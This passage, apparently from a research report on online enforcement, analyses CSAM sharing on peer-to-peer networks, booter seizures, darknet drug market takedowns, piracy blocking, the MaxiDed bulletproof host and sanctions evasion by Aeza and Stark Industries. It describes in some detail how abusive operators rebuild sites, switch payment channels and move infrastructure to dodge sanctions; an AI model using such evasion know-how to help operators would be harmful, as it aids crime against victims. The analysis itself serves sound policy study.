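The counts also don't give a share of all peers, because the software logged only computers with listed files. *Characterization of Contact Offenders and Child Exploitation Material Trafficking*, a later study of five networks between 2011 and 2014, estimated that about 840,000 installations a month shared CSAM worldwide and that the trade was declining. That is about 3 in 10,000 internet users, but most of them don't use these networks, so the share among file sharers must be higher. Envisional cites 100 million users for two leading BitTorrent programs. If the five networks, which included BitTorrent, together had at least that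 many users, the share offering known CSAM in a given month was below 1%.

According to the same study, investigators identified 9.5% of the people arrested for sharing CSAM on these networks as having also committed contact sexual offenses against children. Police choose whom to pursue, so the rate among everyone who shares such files could be higher or lower.

### Why an internet address is not a person

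An internet address identifies a connection at a particular time. Everyone in a household or office may share one address, and many internet providers periodically give customers a new address and reassign the old one to someone else.

Counting addresses exaggerates the number of offenders when one person uses several. Investigators recorded 3,025,530 addresses offering listed files on Gnutella, almost four for every installation. Counting installations can also exaggerate the number, because someone who has two computers or reinstalls the program counts twice. Hurley and colleagues therefore treat the number of installations as a rough upper limit on the number of people offering listed files.

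Counting addresses can also exaggerate the share of users who offend, because several people may use the same address. Suppose 1,000 people use 100 addresses, ten people to each, and two people at different addresses search for CSAM. Those two are 0.2% of the people, but their addresses are 2% of the total. Latapy and colleagues found this effect in their 2007 data. The longer they watched, the more people had used each address, and the share of addresses with at least one CSAM search kept rising. When they instead counted each combination of address and port number, which helps distinguish people who share an address, the share soon settled a little above 0.17%. They concluded that about 2 in 1,000 users had searched for CSAM.

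Few of the people sharing listed files tried to hide their addresses. Less than 1% of the installations on either network ever used Tor. Of the Tor-using installations that investigators saw on at least three days, over 90% later connected without Tor at least once, exposing an address that was probably the user's own.

### How concentrated the supply is

Hurley and colleagues also simulated arrests by deleting groups of installations from the year's records. They then counted the listed files that at least one remaining installation had offered on at least one day. The results for Gnutella were lopsided.

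| Installations removed | Listed files no longer available |
|---|---|
| The 0.01% with the most listed files (about 80) | 41% |
| Every installation in the United States | 30% |
| Those with ten or fewer listed files (about 82% of the total) | Almost none |

*Measuring a year of child pornography trafficking by U.S. computers* (Wolak, Liberatore and Levine, 2013) reports that 244,920 US computers shared known files on Gnutella over the same year, most of them only a few files or for only a few days. Fewer than 1 in 250, or 915 computers, made 100 or more files available. Taking those 915 offline could have cut the number of distinct files by as much as 30%. This matches Hurley and colleagues' result for removing every US installation, which suggests that the other 244,000 computers shared few files that weren't available elsewhere.

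These percentages count distinct files, and the files that disappear are the rare ones. Suppose a single collector is the only source for 41 of a network's 100 files. If people download each of those 41 once a month and each of the other 59 a hundred times, arresting the collector removes 41% of the files but only 0.7% of the downloads. This could matter a great deal to a child whose images were in the collection, but someone searching for any such material would barely notice.

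The simulation's assumptions also favor the police. It selects the largest collectors with a full year's records already available, and it assumes that nobody replaces them. The top 100 collectors were also spread across countries, with only 57 in the United States.

The supply of pirated material also seems to be concentrated. InformationWeek's *100 P2P Users Produce 75% Of Files Downloaded* describes research that traced three-quarters of BitTorrent downloads to about 100 uploaders, who were mostly motivated by money. Because this figure is a share of downloads, it is a better measure of what people obtained than the 41% is.

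### Distributed storage

The InterPlanetary File System (IPFS) is a newer network that stores files across about 30,000 machines. A file's address comes from a hash of its contents, so any machine with a copy can supply it. People without the software can fetch files through websites called gateways.

*Guardians of the Galaxy* (Sokoto, Balduf et al., 2024) examined 368,762 files from a denylist based mostly on complaints to Protocol Labs, the largest contributor to IPFS's development. About 88% were listed for copyright reasons, and most of these were academic papers and textbooks from pirate libraries. Another 5.8% were listed for phishing, mainly imitation login pages that steal passwords. Terrorist content made up 0.06% and potential CSAM less than 0.01%. The breakdown is approximate because the researchers used a language model to sort the 53% of files they could not classify in other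 ways.

The breakdown also covers only complaints, which copyright agencies send in bulk, while someone who uses IPFS to share CSAM privately may never attract one. We therefore can't infer from the tiny CSAM figure how much CSAM IPFS holds.

To estimate demand, the researchers logged the files that other machines requested. On an average day they saw requests for about 14,000 denylisted files and 42 million others, or 0.034%. This share is a minimum, because the denylist contains only reported files, and files had been on the network for an average of 713 days before Protocol Labs listed them. The mix of requests also differed greatly from the mix of files. In January 2024, phishing accounted for about half of the requests for denylisted material.

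Removing the biggest hosts of denylisted files would probably leave most of the files available. Two machines hosted more than 60% of them, which looks even more concentrated than Gnutella, but fewer than 0.1% were on only one machine. Blocking the files at the gateways would be easier, but only the gateways that Protocol Labs ran applied its whole denylist. Other public gateways blocked less than 20% of the list.

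### Two rates on one network

Envisional estimated that 98.8% of the content on eDonkey was copyrighted, and Latapy and colleagues found that 0.2% of searches there were for CSAM. Suppose that 988 of every 1,000 searches are for pirated material and two are for CSAM, for a combined abuse rate of 99%. If searches for CSAM rose fivefold, replacing searches for pirated material, the rate would still be 99%. If half the people looking for pirated films subscribed to a streaming service instead, the number of abusive searches would fall sharply, but children would be no safer.

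In the 2007 data, the 0.2% amounts to about 250,000 searches for CSAM in ten weeks.

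## What happens after a site or service is taken down

When police close an abusive site, some of the activity on it stops, some continues on the same site at a new address, and some moves to competitors. The net effect of the takedown is the share that stops:

e = 1 − (R + M) / B

B is the activity before the takedown, R is the activity left on the target, including any successor its operators open, and M is the activity that moves elsewhere. The e here is the same as in the formula for the harm that remains.

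The effect usually fades, so we also need to know how long the activity takes to recover. A closure that stops a tenth of the abuse for three months prevents slightly more of it than one that stops all of it for a week.

Researchers can rarely follow individual users from one site to another, so they mostly compare total activity on all the sites they can see before and after a closure, and treat the shortfall as the effect. The estimated effect then depends on the baseline. If a trade was growing by 5% a month and returns to its pre-closure level four months after the closure, it has fully recovered relative to that level but is still 18% below what it would have reached if the growth had continued.

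### The booter seizures of 2022 and 2023

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site or a home connection with traffic until it stops working. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and a typical attack lasts five to ten minutes. Customers include teenagers who want to disrupt an online exam or disconnect an opponent from a game.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studies the largest police campaign against booters. On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. On May 5, 2023, police seized 13 more, belonging to 11 booters. The researchers hosted the warning page that appeared at the seized addresses, so they could count the visitors.

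An operator who loses a domain but still has the site's code can buy another domain. Of the 48 booters in the first group, 25 came back, with a median delay of 19 hours. Most changed only the ending of the old name. All 11 in the second group came back, with a median delay of 42 hours. Operators also got the new sites working faster, with the median time after registering a domain falling from eight hours to two.

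Nine of the 11 booters in the second seizure had already come back once, so police were mostly dealing with operators who had proved willing to rebuild. The 23 who gave up after the first wave were no longer in the count. The rise in the return rate, from about half to all, therefore doesn't mean that the second seizure was less disruptive. One of the operators who left had offered the site's source code for sale, and another advertised for freelance programming work.

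Customers were slower to return than the sites. The original domains had drawn 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. The replacements settled at around 5,000, and Vu and colleagues put the loss of traffic at 80 to 90%. The seized addresses continued to receive visits for months, but these shouldn't count as remaining activity on the sites. Some came from software whose owners had apparently not noticed the closure, including one customer's program that was still ordering three-hour attacks months after the first seizures.

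The purpose of the seizures was to reduce attacks, so we can't judge them by the seized brands alone, which would put e at 0.8 or more. The researchers had four sources of data on attacks. Two are networks of decoy machines. Booters often send small requests, with the victim's address forged as the sender, to badly configured machines that reply to the victim with much more data. The decoys imitate these machines and record the attempts. The third source is alerts from customers of the security company Netscout, and the fourth is the running attack totals that about three-quarters of booters publish on their own sites.

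| Source | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Fall | Fall after adjusting for trend and season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| Netscout, attack types common among booters | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 18% | 13% |

The last column is calculated from the coefficients in the paper's statistical models. For Hopscotch, the coefficient is −0.499, which gives a fall of 1 − exp(−0.499), or 39%. These estimates are imprecise, and the Hopscotch data are compatible with any fall between 3% and 62%. Vu and colleagues put the overall fall at 20 to 40%. All four sources show a rebound within about six weeks, and none shows a statistically significant effect from the second wave.

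Suppose attacks fell by 30% and stayed down for the full six weeks. The share of a year's attacks that the first wave prevented would be

0.30 × 6/52 ≈ 3.5%.

If attacks recovered steadily over the six weeks, the figure would be half that. Keeping attacks 30% lower all year would take almost nine such operations, each as effective as the first, but the second was less effective.

Even 3.5% may be too high, because attacks often dip around Christmas. For Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, the models estimate a dip of 37% in the Hopscotch data and 18% in Netscout's, almost the same as the falls a year later. The other two sources show no significant dip in 2021. Vu and colleagues think the seizures did have an effect because only the 2022 fall appears in all four sources, but they treat their estimates as an upper bound.

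The seizures covered half of all booters but a much smaller share of the attacks. Two large booters, which together reported more than half of all attacks, survived both waves but didn't grow any faster afterward. The recovery came from small new booters, none of which captured much of the market. After an earlier operation in December 2018, when police seized 15 domains, customers went mainly to the large survivors. Attacks recovered in about the same time in both cases, so it seems to matter little whether a dominant competitor is ready to take over.

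American companies had registered 43 of the first 49 booter domains, and registrars and security firms in the United States helped to suspend them, but the attacks resumed anyway. Abuse can return after a takedown even when companies cooperate, so we can't assume that the lack of a central operator is to blame whenever abuse returns on a permissionless network.

### Silk Road and Operation Onymous

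Unlike booters, darknet markets usually close for good after a seizure. Police who find the server tend to find the operator and the money too. It is unclear how much of the trade then moves to other markets.

*Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* (Soska and Christin, 2015) estimated sales from customer reviews. Silk Road, the first successful darknet market, and several of its rivals required buyers to review each order. The researchers copied the markets' pages every few days and matched each review to the listed price at about that time. They discarded absurd prices, because vendors who want to pause sales often raise the price to something nobody would pay instead of deleting the listing and losing its reviews. They also assumed that each order was for a single unit, so their totals are closer to a minimum than a best guess. The two wrote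 their analyses independently, and their totals never differed by more than 10%.

In the summer of 2013, Silk Road was selling about $300,000 worth of goods a day, mostly drugs. Police closed it at the start of October, arrested its founder and confiscated the money it was holding for buyers and sellers. An existing rival, Black Market Reloaded, soon made up for much of the lost trade. Black Market Reloaded closed within two months, and so did Sheep, another market that Silk Road's users had moved to, whose operators apparently took their customers' money. Even so, by late January 2014 total sales across the remaining markets were well above the total before Silk Road closed.

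Sales therefore recovered from the loss of a near-monopoly in less than four months. How far they fell in the meantime is unclear, because Soska and Christin have no data for the weeks just before the closure and no usable sales figures for Sheep.

Operation Onymous followed in November 2014. Police from the United States and 16 European countries arrested 17 people and closed several markets, including Silk Road 2.0, which former staff of the original had set up. Soska and Christin found that total sales recovered to more than half their earlier level within weeks.

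Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, tried to find out where the dealers had gone. They compared dealers' names across five large markets, checking near-matches by hand, and looked for each dealer on the two that survived, Agora and Evolution. Earlier researchers had cited growth on the surviving markets as a sign of displacement, but that growth could have had other sources.

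Very few dealers moved from the closed markets to the surviving ones. Among those who had sold only on the closed markets, 6% were selling on Agora or Evolution four weeks later and 8% after 12 weeks, compared with 75% and 81% of dealers who had been on the surviving markets all along. Ordinary turnover therefore explains some of the disappearances, but not most of them.

Sales recovered, however, even though hundreds of dealers seemed to have disappeared. The number of reviews fell for nine weeks, including on the two markets that police had left alone, and then rose far above its previous peak. Either the missing dealers came back under new names, which they had good reason to do once their old names were on a police server, or other dealers served their customers. The difference matters a great deal for deterrence, though not for the volume of drugs sold, because hundreds of dealers quit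 in one case and only changed names in the other. We can't tell from the data which happened, and some dealers may also have moved to smaller markets or to the street.

Prices didn't rise either. They should have if drugs had become scarce or if dealers had wanted more money for taking a greater risk. But the researchers tracked the price of each listing from week to week, so they would have missed the effect of a change in who was selling. If the cheapest dealers had left and the rest had kept their prices the same, buyers would have paid more, but the measure wouldn't have risen.

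If sales ran at half their former level for nine weeks and then recovered at once, Onymous prevented about 9% of a year's trade (0.5 × 9/52). That is a better result than the booter seizures achieved, but the data are weaker. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni relied on one independent researcher's incomplete copies of the markets and didn't attempt significance tests. The slump also ended at New Year, and because their data began in January 2014, they couldn't check whether sales normally fall in December.

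Fraud did comparable damage in the same period. A large theft at Silk Road 2.0 in early 2014 depressed total sales until April. In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, by then the largest market, disappeared with their customers' money, which is known as an exit scam. Darknet markets close often, with or without police action, so part of a seizure's effect is to bring forward a closure that would have happened anyway.

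### Archetyp

In June 2025 police closed Archetyp, then among the largest drug markets in the West. Archetyp had 3,200 vendors, more than 600,000 users and at least €250 million in sales over five years, according to *Largest illegal trading platform for drugs taken down* (2025), a press release from Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinated the case. Police arrested eight people, including the market's creator.

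The best record of what followed is a series of bulletins from Australia's National Drug and Alcohol Research Centre, which regularly counts drug listings on English-language darknet markets. The baseline comes from *Trends in the availability and types of drugs sold on the internet* (Man, Sutherland and colleagues, 2025), the September figure from the November 2025 bulletin (Man and colleagues, 2025), and the June 2025 and May 2026 figures from Man and colleagues (2026).

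| Month | Drug listings | Compared with May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025, before the closure | 39,554 | 100% |
| June 2025 | 26,462 | 67% |
| September 2025 | 39,288 | 99% |
| May 2026 | 55,785 | 141% |

The initial drop of about 13,100 listings nearly equals Archetyp's peak of 13,424, so at first the other markets had taken on almost none of its listings. Three months later the gap had closed. The three largest markets still in the count, Drughub, Dark Matter and Torzon, together had at least 9,000 more listings in September than in May.

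On this evidence, e was about a third in June and close to zero by September. But the totals leave out Abacus, another very large market, because its anti-robot puzzles made regular counting too laborious. Abacus had 10,766 listings at the team's last full count, in November 2024, and it vanished in July 2025. Adding those listings raises the May total to about 50,300, which makes the September total 22% lower than May's instead of 1% lower.

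*Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam*, an analysis by the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, describes how Archetyp's customers rushed to Abacus after Archetyp was taken down. This gave Abacus its best month ever, with $6.3 million in sales in June. Late that month, users began to complain that they couldn't withdraw their money. Average deposits fell from $230,000 a day to $13,000, and the site went offline in early July. TRM Labs thinks the administrators probably took the money and left, partly because becoming the biggest market had made them the obvious next target. It can't rule out that police secretly seized the site.

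If that account is right, one police operation led to two closures, and the 22% is the fairer estimate for September. But exit scams can also happen without a police operation. Of the five markets that closed in the year to September 2025, police closed only Archetyp.

The trade was also growing before the closure, which complicates the comparison. Man and colleagues estimated that listings had increased by 5.1% a month over the previous year. At that rate there would have been about 48,300 listings by September, and the actual number was 19% lower. They warn that the growth rate was probably inflated, because they had started counting some markets that were already large.

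The same problem affects the May 2026 total, which includes about 8,900 listings from seven markets that the team added that year. Without those markets, and without Dark Matter, which the team couldn't count properly that month, the total is still 19% above the level before Archetyp closed. The number of listings had therefore recovered by then on any reasonable baseline.

The number of listings is a poor guide to sales, however. Soska and Christin found that average daily sales per listing on Evolution fell from $85 to $19 between July and September 2014 as new vendors joined. A vendor who opens shops on three markets after a closure triples the number of listings without selling any more drugs. Thousands of new listings in the summer of 2025 might come from vendors spreading their risk across markets.

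Worldwide payment data can't show whether closing Archetyp reduced darknet trade, because the market was too small a part of the total. Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025* reports a TRM Labs estimate that cryptocurrency flows tied to darknet markets rose by 20% that year, and CybersecAsia reports another estimate that they totaled nearly $2.6 billion. Archetyp's sales averaged around €50 million a year, roughly 2% of that total. TRM Labs also estimates that Russian-language markets took more than 97% of the world's darknet drug revenue in 2024. Even if Archetyp's entire trade had disappeared for good, growth elsewhere would easily have hidden the loss.

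### Piracy sites

A fall in film or music piracy isn't the same as a gain for the people who made the work. Suppose 1,000 people lose the site where they watch pirated films. Nine hundred find another, 80 do something else instead, and 20 pay for a film. Then e is 0.1, but only 20 of the 100 people who stopped pirating became customers. To find out whether a closure helped the film industry, researchers also have to measure legal sales, ideally by comparing places where many people used the site with places where few did.

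Sites also differ in what a closure removes. Megaupload, which the US authorities shut down in January 2012, stored files on its own servers, so the copies went offline with the site. Kino.to, a German-language site that police closed in 2011, mostly collected links to films stored elsewhere. The Pirate Bay only lists torrents, and the list stays online when a court orders internet providers to block the site. The block stops those providers' customers from reaching the site directly, but they can get around it with a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another network.

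Police have also targeted the original suppliers of pirated files, the "warez scene" groups that compete to release films, games and software first. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni describe an earlier study by Décary-Hétu, which found that after several large international operations against the scene, neither the number of active groups nor the number of files they released changed significantly.

Blocking many sites at once should work better than blocking one, because it leaves fewer users with another site they already know. If there were 20 equally popular pirate sites and each user knew three of them at random, blocking one would leave every user with at least two familiar alternatives. Blocking 15 would leave 40% of users with none (15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18), and blocking 19 would leave 85% with none. Those users would have to look for something new, and they might choose a paid service, particularly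 if it's easier to find than the remaining pirate sites.

Timing matters for the same reason. If a court blocked the 15 sites one by one over several years, users could learn a new address after each block and would always have one that worked. Closing many sites at once leaves users without alternatives, but only until someone opens new ones. The booter seizures removed half of a market in a single day, and attacks still recovered in six weeks.

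### What makes a closure last

Operators and customers lose different things when a site closes, and the losses that are hardest to replace do the most lasting damage.

A vendor's most valuable asset on a darknet market is reputation, because buyers sending money to a stranger have little to go on except reviews. Vendors have found ways to keep their reputations after a takedown, which would otherwise hurt them badly. Fares, writing for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, describes how Archetyp's vendors reappeared on forums within hours. They signed their messages with the cryptographic keys they had used before, so old customers could verify who they were. Archetyp had grown by welcoming vendors from closed markets in this way. Fares doesn't say how many of the 3,200 vendors managed it, so the account can't be compared directly with the 6 to 8% who kept their names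 after Onymous.

A market's own reputation is harder to move. Buyers pay the market, which holds the money until the goods arrive, so they have to trust its operators not to steal it. Fares reports that a fake "Archetyp V2" appeared within two days of the closure, and that scammers posed as well-known vendors. Customers who have just lost a deposit have reason to hesitate before making another. After each major closure or theft, Soska and Christin saw buyers shift toward cannabis, which carries lighter penalties than most other drugs. The mix of products took two to three months to return to normal, which they interpret as the time it takes for confidence to recover. Police have also exploited the rush to a new market. In Operation Bayonet in 2017, many people fleeing one closed market went to another that police already controlled.

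Booters depend more on being easy to find, because their customers are mostly casual and not very skilled. Vu and colleagues saw no visits through Tor, and three-quarters of the internet addresses they recorded visited only one of the seized sites. Such customers may not know that their booter has reopened under a slightly different name unless they follow its Telegram channel. A popular site that listed working booters shut itself down after the first wave, which removed another way to find one. In 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency sent Google at least 25 requests to remove booters from its search results, and they have almost disappeared from search engines. This may last longer than the effect of seizing domains, because a new domain doesn't bring back a search ranking. But the study's attack data end in June 2023, before these requests, so they can't show whether removing booters from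 search results reduced attacks.

The effort needed to rebuild also varies widely. A booter operator needs a new domain and perhaps an hour's work. A new drug market, as Man and colleagues note, can take several months of development, testing and recruiting vendors before it is fully running. That effort and delay help explain why seized markets seldom return in their old form, especially when the founder is in custody. They do much less to keep the trade down if other markets are already open, as they were when Archetyp closed, because vendors don't have to wait for a replacement.

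A closure has a lasting effect, then, only if rebuilding is hard for competitors too. There is some sign of this in the West. TRM Labs counted 42% fewer new darknet markets in 2024 than in 2023, and judged most of the new Western ones to be flimsy sites built for a quick profit. Yet worldwide cryptocurrency-based drug sales grew by more than 19% that year, to nearly $2.4 billion.

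## What pressure on hosting, payments and software developers achieves

Operators who lose a site can usually open another, but each time they need servers, network connections and a way to collect money. Police and governments therefore also put pressure on the companies that supply these things. The result depends on how much of the abuse relies on a supplier and how easily its customers can switch. If a supplier serves a share s of the abuse, and abusers replace a share r of what they lose when it refuses them, total abuse falls by

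s × (1 − r).

Suppose 15 companies host half of all abusive servers. If all 15 refuse to host them but abusers replace nine-tenths of those servers elsewhere, the total falls by only 5%.

The best evidence on both quantities comes from MaxiDed, a bulletproof host that Dutch and Thai police closed in May 2018. Police recovered its internal database, and *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) uses it to study more than seven years of orders, payments and prices. Two of its authors worked for the Dutch police unit that supplied the records. Police had wiretapped the server for over two years before the seizure, and the intercepted data matched the database, so the operators are unlikely to have doctored it.

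### How a MaxiDed rental worked

Early bulletproof hosts ran their own networks. Complaints piled up against the same blocks of internet addresses, which made the hosts easy to spot, and other networks could block or disconnect them. Arnold (2025), in a history of the business for the anti-spam organization Spamhaus, describes these hosts as declining but still relevant.

MaxiDed was a marketplace that advertised on the open web and had no network or IP addresses of its own. When police closed it, it was selling 2,921 server packages that explicitly allowed abuse. The largest of the five rivals that Noroozian and colleagues compared it with had 55.

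A typical rental went through these stages:

1. An ordinary hosting company, called the upstream provider, offered a server for rent on its website or at auction.
2. One of 14 outside merchants copied the offer into MaxiDed's catalog, raised the price and ticked boxes for the abuse it would allow, such as sending spam or scanning the internet for vulnerable machines.
3. A customer chose the package and paid MaxiDed in advance. The customer saw only MaxiDed's name and didn't know that a merchant was involved.
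4. MaxiDed kept 20% and owed the rest to the merchant, who rented the server from the upstream provider only after the customer had paid.

On a $150 rental, MaxiDed kept $30. The merchant got $120 and had to pay the upstream provider out of that.

MaxiDed's staff knew what customers were doing. In one exchange, a customer complained that a server had stopped responding. An administrator replied that the upstream provider had blocked the server's address, and assigned a new one. The customer then admitted to running a botnet's control server and attack software on the machine and asked for a fresh installation, which the administrator provided. Before the closure, one of the researchers asked for a server to control a botnet. The public catalog did not mention botnets, but staff sent links to suitable packages.

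### Who bore the risk of removal

If an upstream provider shut down a server after complaints, the customer lost the rest of the rent, because MaxiDed paid no refunds and the merchant had already received the money. Some customers also had to pay an "abuse fee", $300 in one case, to get a suspended server back. "Bulletproof" is therefore a misleading name for what MaxiDed sold, and Noroozian and colleagues prefer "agile abuse enabler".

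Customers limited their losses by renting servers for shorter periods for riskier uses. The table groups servers by the riskiest use their package allowed. The prices are for packages on offer, and the other columns describe servers that customers rented.

| Riskiest use allowed | Median monthly price | Median lease | Cut off early | Median days lost if cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse | $50 | 91 days | 15.7% | 10 |
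| File sharing, streaming, pornography | $67 | 92 days | 18.2% | 23 |
| Chained VPNs, round-the-clock torrent sharing | $55 | 90 days | 23.0% | 28 |
| Spam tools, gambling, unlicensed pharmacies | $108 | 61 days | 19.6% | 13 |
| Scanning other networks | $164 | 46 days | 15.4% | 3 |
| Forging the sender's address, mostly for denial-of-service attacks | $174 | 31 days | 19.2% | 6 |

The 23% in the third row is the highest cut-off rate for any group. Across all servers that allowed abuse, the rate was about 20%, not far above the 15.7% for servers that didn't. But customers also abused servers that didn't allow it, so 15.7% isn't the rate for innocent customers.

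These percentages understate how strongly upstream providers reacted to the worst abuse, because a server on a 31-day lease has less time to attract complaints than one on a 91-day lease. Dividing each rate by the lease length shows that upstream providers cut off about 0.6% a day of the servers that allowed forged addresses, between three and four times the rate of 0.17% a day for those that allowed no abuse. Because the leases were short, customers lost little when their servers were cut off.

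The expected loss of rent is the chance of an early cut-off multiplied by the share of the lease that it wastes. For forged addresses, that is

0.192 × 6/31 ≈ 3.7%,

or about $6 on a $174 server. The highest figure in the table, for VPNs and torrent sharing, is about 7%. These calculations treat medians as averages and leave out the work of setting up a new server, which could matter more than the rent to someone running a large botnet. But they suggest that complaints to upstream providers imposed only a small tax on MaxiDed's customers.

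Hosts that run their own networks offer more durable service. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, the security company Censys reported that half of the malicious activity from well-known bulletproof networks had stopped after 43 days, compared with ten days for ordinary cloud servers and six for home connections. The comparison is partly circular, because security researchers call a network bulletproof when abuse persists on it.

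### Testing the choke points

Two **merchants** supplied 89% of MaxiDed's packages that allowed abuse and made 70% of the sales, so losing both would have hurt it badly. The paper's discussion puts their share of sales at 94%, but an earlier passage gives that figure for five merchants combined, so 70% is more plausible. Merchants therefore look like the best target, but the researchers could identify the role of these two only because police had seized the database. The two could also move to another marketplace, and they probably lost little from MaxiDed's closure beyond the money it still owed them.

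**Upstream providers** were far more numerous, and the merchants bought servers from 394 of them. Fifteen hosted half of the abuse-permitting servers that MaxiDed sold, and 57 hosted 80%. The two leading merchants had only five of those 15 in common, which suggests that merchants could find substitutes and that the 15 weren't a choke point. The merchant who specialized in riskier servers moved from one provider to another over time and never ran short, even of servers for scanning or forging addresses.

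Noroozian and colleagues also note that customers bought only about 20% of the abuse-permitting packages, which they take as a sign of oversupply. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a merchant could copy thousands of offers into the catalog without renting any of the servers, so an unsold package did not mean an idle server. It is more convincing that the supply of risky servers had no gaps, which suggests that r, the share of lost servers that merchants could replace, was close to 1.

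An upstream provider that wanted to refuse MaxiDed's merchants would also have had trouble finding them. The researchers checked the public ownership records for servers at 22 reputable providers. In 76% of cases, the records listed no customer of the provider, and none of the records named MaxiDed. Detection methods that look for suspicious resellers in these records would have missed most of the business. Complaints would have counted against the upstream provider, and would have looked few relative to its many lawful customers.

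**Payment companies** were a choke point for a while. MaxiDed offered 23 ways to pay over the years, but 44% of its revenue, $1.49 million, came through WebMoney, a Russian online payment service. MaxiDed also paid all its merchants through WebMoney and one other service. If WebMoney had refused to serve MaxiDed in the early years, it could have interrupted payments in both directions.

MaxiDed had prepared for pressure on its payment channels. It began accepting Bitcoin around the end of 2013, before PayPal became harder to use in 2015. It added eight more cryptocurrencies around the end of 2017 and dropped PayPal in early 2018. By the time MaxiDed closed, it had taken in $1.32 million through Bitcoin, which was about to overtake WebMoney. Noroozian and colleagues cite a study by Brunt and colleagues of a booter whose regulated payment channel had been disrupted. The booter's profits fell,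 but it switched to cryptocurrency and still made money. Payment pressure can therefore reduce an abusive business's profits without closing it, and it probably worked better before cryptocurrency was a practical alternative.

**Blocklists** are lists of dangerous addresses that browsers, mail systems and companies use to filter traffic. A host's customers can't profit much from a server that potential victims' software blocks, so a good blocklist would reduce harm even if the server stayed online. In 2017, MaxiDed's servers hosted 3,573 registered domains. Of the blocklists the researchers checked, Spamhaus's flagged the most, 696 domains (19%). Google's flagged 71 (2%).

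Those shares understate the lists' success rates, because some of the domains were harmless and others were involved in abuse that the lists don't cover, such as film piracy. But the shares are low enough to explain why customers kept renting.

### Thin profits

Hosts charged modestly more for servers on which they allowed abuse. The median virtual server cost $35 a month if abuse was allowed and $25 if it wasn't, a markup of 40%. For physical servers the prices were $146 and $95, a markup of 54%. These figures compare medians rather than matched servers, so part of the difference could come from better hardware. The riskiest packages cost three and a half times as much as those that allowed no abuse.

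MaxiDed took in $3.4 million over seven years. After paying merchants and upstream providers, it had about $281,000 left to cover wages, offices and equipment. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that a small rise in costs might have made the business unsustainable. Police could raise costs without shutting anything down, for instance by making the threat of prosecution credible enough that operators spend more on hiding.

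The accounts contain two reasons to doubt this. Customers were already paying much more for the riskiest uses, so MaxiDed might have been able to pass on some of the extra cost. Its owners also made money from DepFile, a file-sharing service and major hub for CSAM that they ran on servers rented through MaxiDed. DepFile never paid the $399,123 it owed for the servers, and it made a profit of about $4.4 million between 2013 and 2018.

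MaxiDed lost $491,000 in 2017 and the first months of 2018. Even if DepFile had run up its entire debt in that period, MaxiDed would still have lost about $92,000 without that debt. The owners kept MaxiDed open anyway, presumably because it supplied DepFile with cheap servers. Pressure on a host's profits may not close it if its owners value it more as a supplier to another criminal business.

### Sanctions on Aeza and Stark Industries

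Sanctions put pressure on suppliers in many industries at once. In July 2025 the United States sanctioned Aeza Group, a hosting company based in St. Petersburg. According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, Aeza had served a ransomware gang, the operators of password-stealing malware and BlackSprut, a Russian drug market. The sanctions cover Aeza, four of its leaders and three affiliates. Americans may not do business with any of them, or with a company they own at least half of, and the Treasury can fine a supplier that unknowingly breaks this rule.

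Less than three weeks later, the security company Silent Push detected some of Aeza's addresses moving to a network run by a company called Hypercore. *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (Associated Press, 2025) reports that the United States named Hypercore as an Aeza front company in November. The UK government sanctioned Aeza Group itself on the same day. Hypercore therefore had about four months before sanctions naming it required US suppliers to refuse its business.

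Stark Industries had even more time to prepare for European Union sanctions. The hosting company appeared two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and became a source of pro-Russian cyberattacks. The EU sanctioned it and its Moldovan owners, the Neculiti brothers, on May 20, 2025. News of the plan had leaked 12 days earlier, and *One Step Ahead*, by the threat intelligence firm Recorded Future, dates the first transfer of Stark's Russian infrastructure to April 10. On May 29 the business took a new name, THE.Hosting, under a Dutch company called WorkTitans, according to the full report (Recorded Future, 2025).

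The machines followed more slowly. Censys counted more than 200,000 hosts on Stark's old network in May and June. The number began to fall in late July, as hosts appeared on the WorkTitans network, and the old network was empty by late November.

Censys checked whether these were the same systems by tracking their machine names. Operators often set up Windows servers by copying a template, and every copy keeps the template's machine name, which anyone can read through the server's remote-desktop service. As names disappeared from the old network, the same names appeared on the new one at nearly the same rate. This strongly suggests that someone was moving the business by an automated process, though it doesn't prove that each customer moved. The new network ended up smaller, perhaps because some customers left or because the operator put the same customers on fewer addresses.

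KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) reports that the EU sanctioned only one of the two companies that provided Stark's main connections to the rest of the internet. The other, the Dutch firm MIRhosting, became the sole connection for WorkTitans. Six months after the sanctions, in the week of Denmark's local elections, pro-Russian attackers used the networks of MIRhosting and WorkTitans more than any others against Danish government bodies, according to data that the newspaper de Volkskrant reviewed. MIRhosting replied that it had found no sign of this in its traffic.

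In May 2026, almost exactly a year after the sanctions, Dutch financial investigators arrested two men on suspicion of breaking sanctions law and seized more than 800 servers (The Record, *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations*, 2026). The investigators did not name the companies, but DutchNews.nl (2026) matched their description to Stark and WorkTitans, and other news organizations identified MIRhosting as the company that provided the connection.

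The case may depend on when Stark transferred its infrastructure. Investigators allege that Stark moved it to a front company after the sanctions took effect. MIRhosting's founder, one of the two men arrested, told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the equipment and customers had already changed hands by then, and denied any attempt to evade the sanctions.

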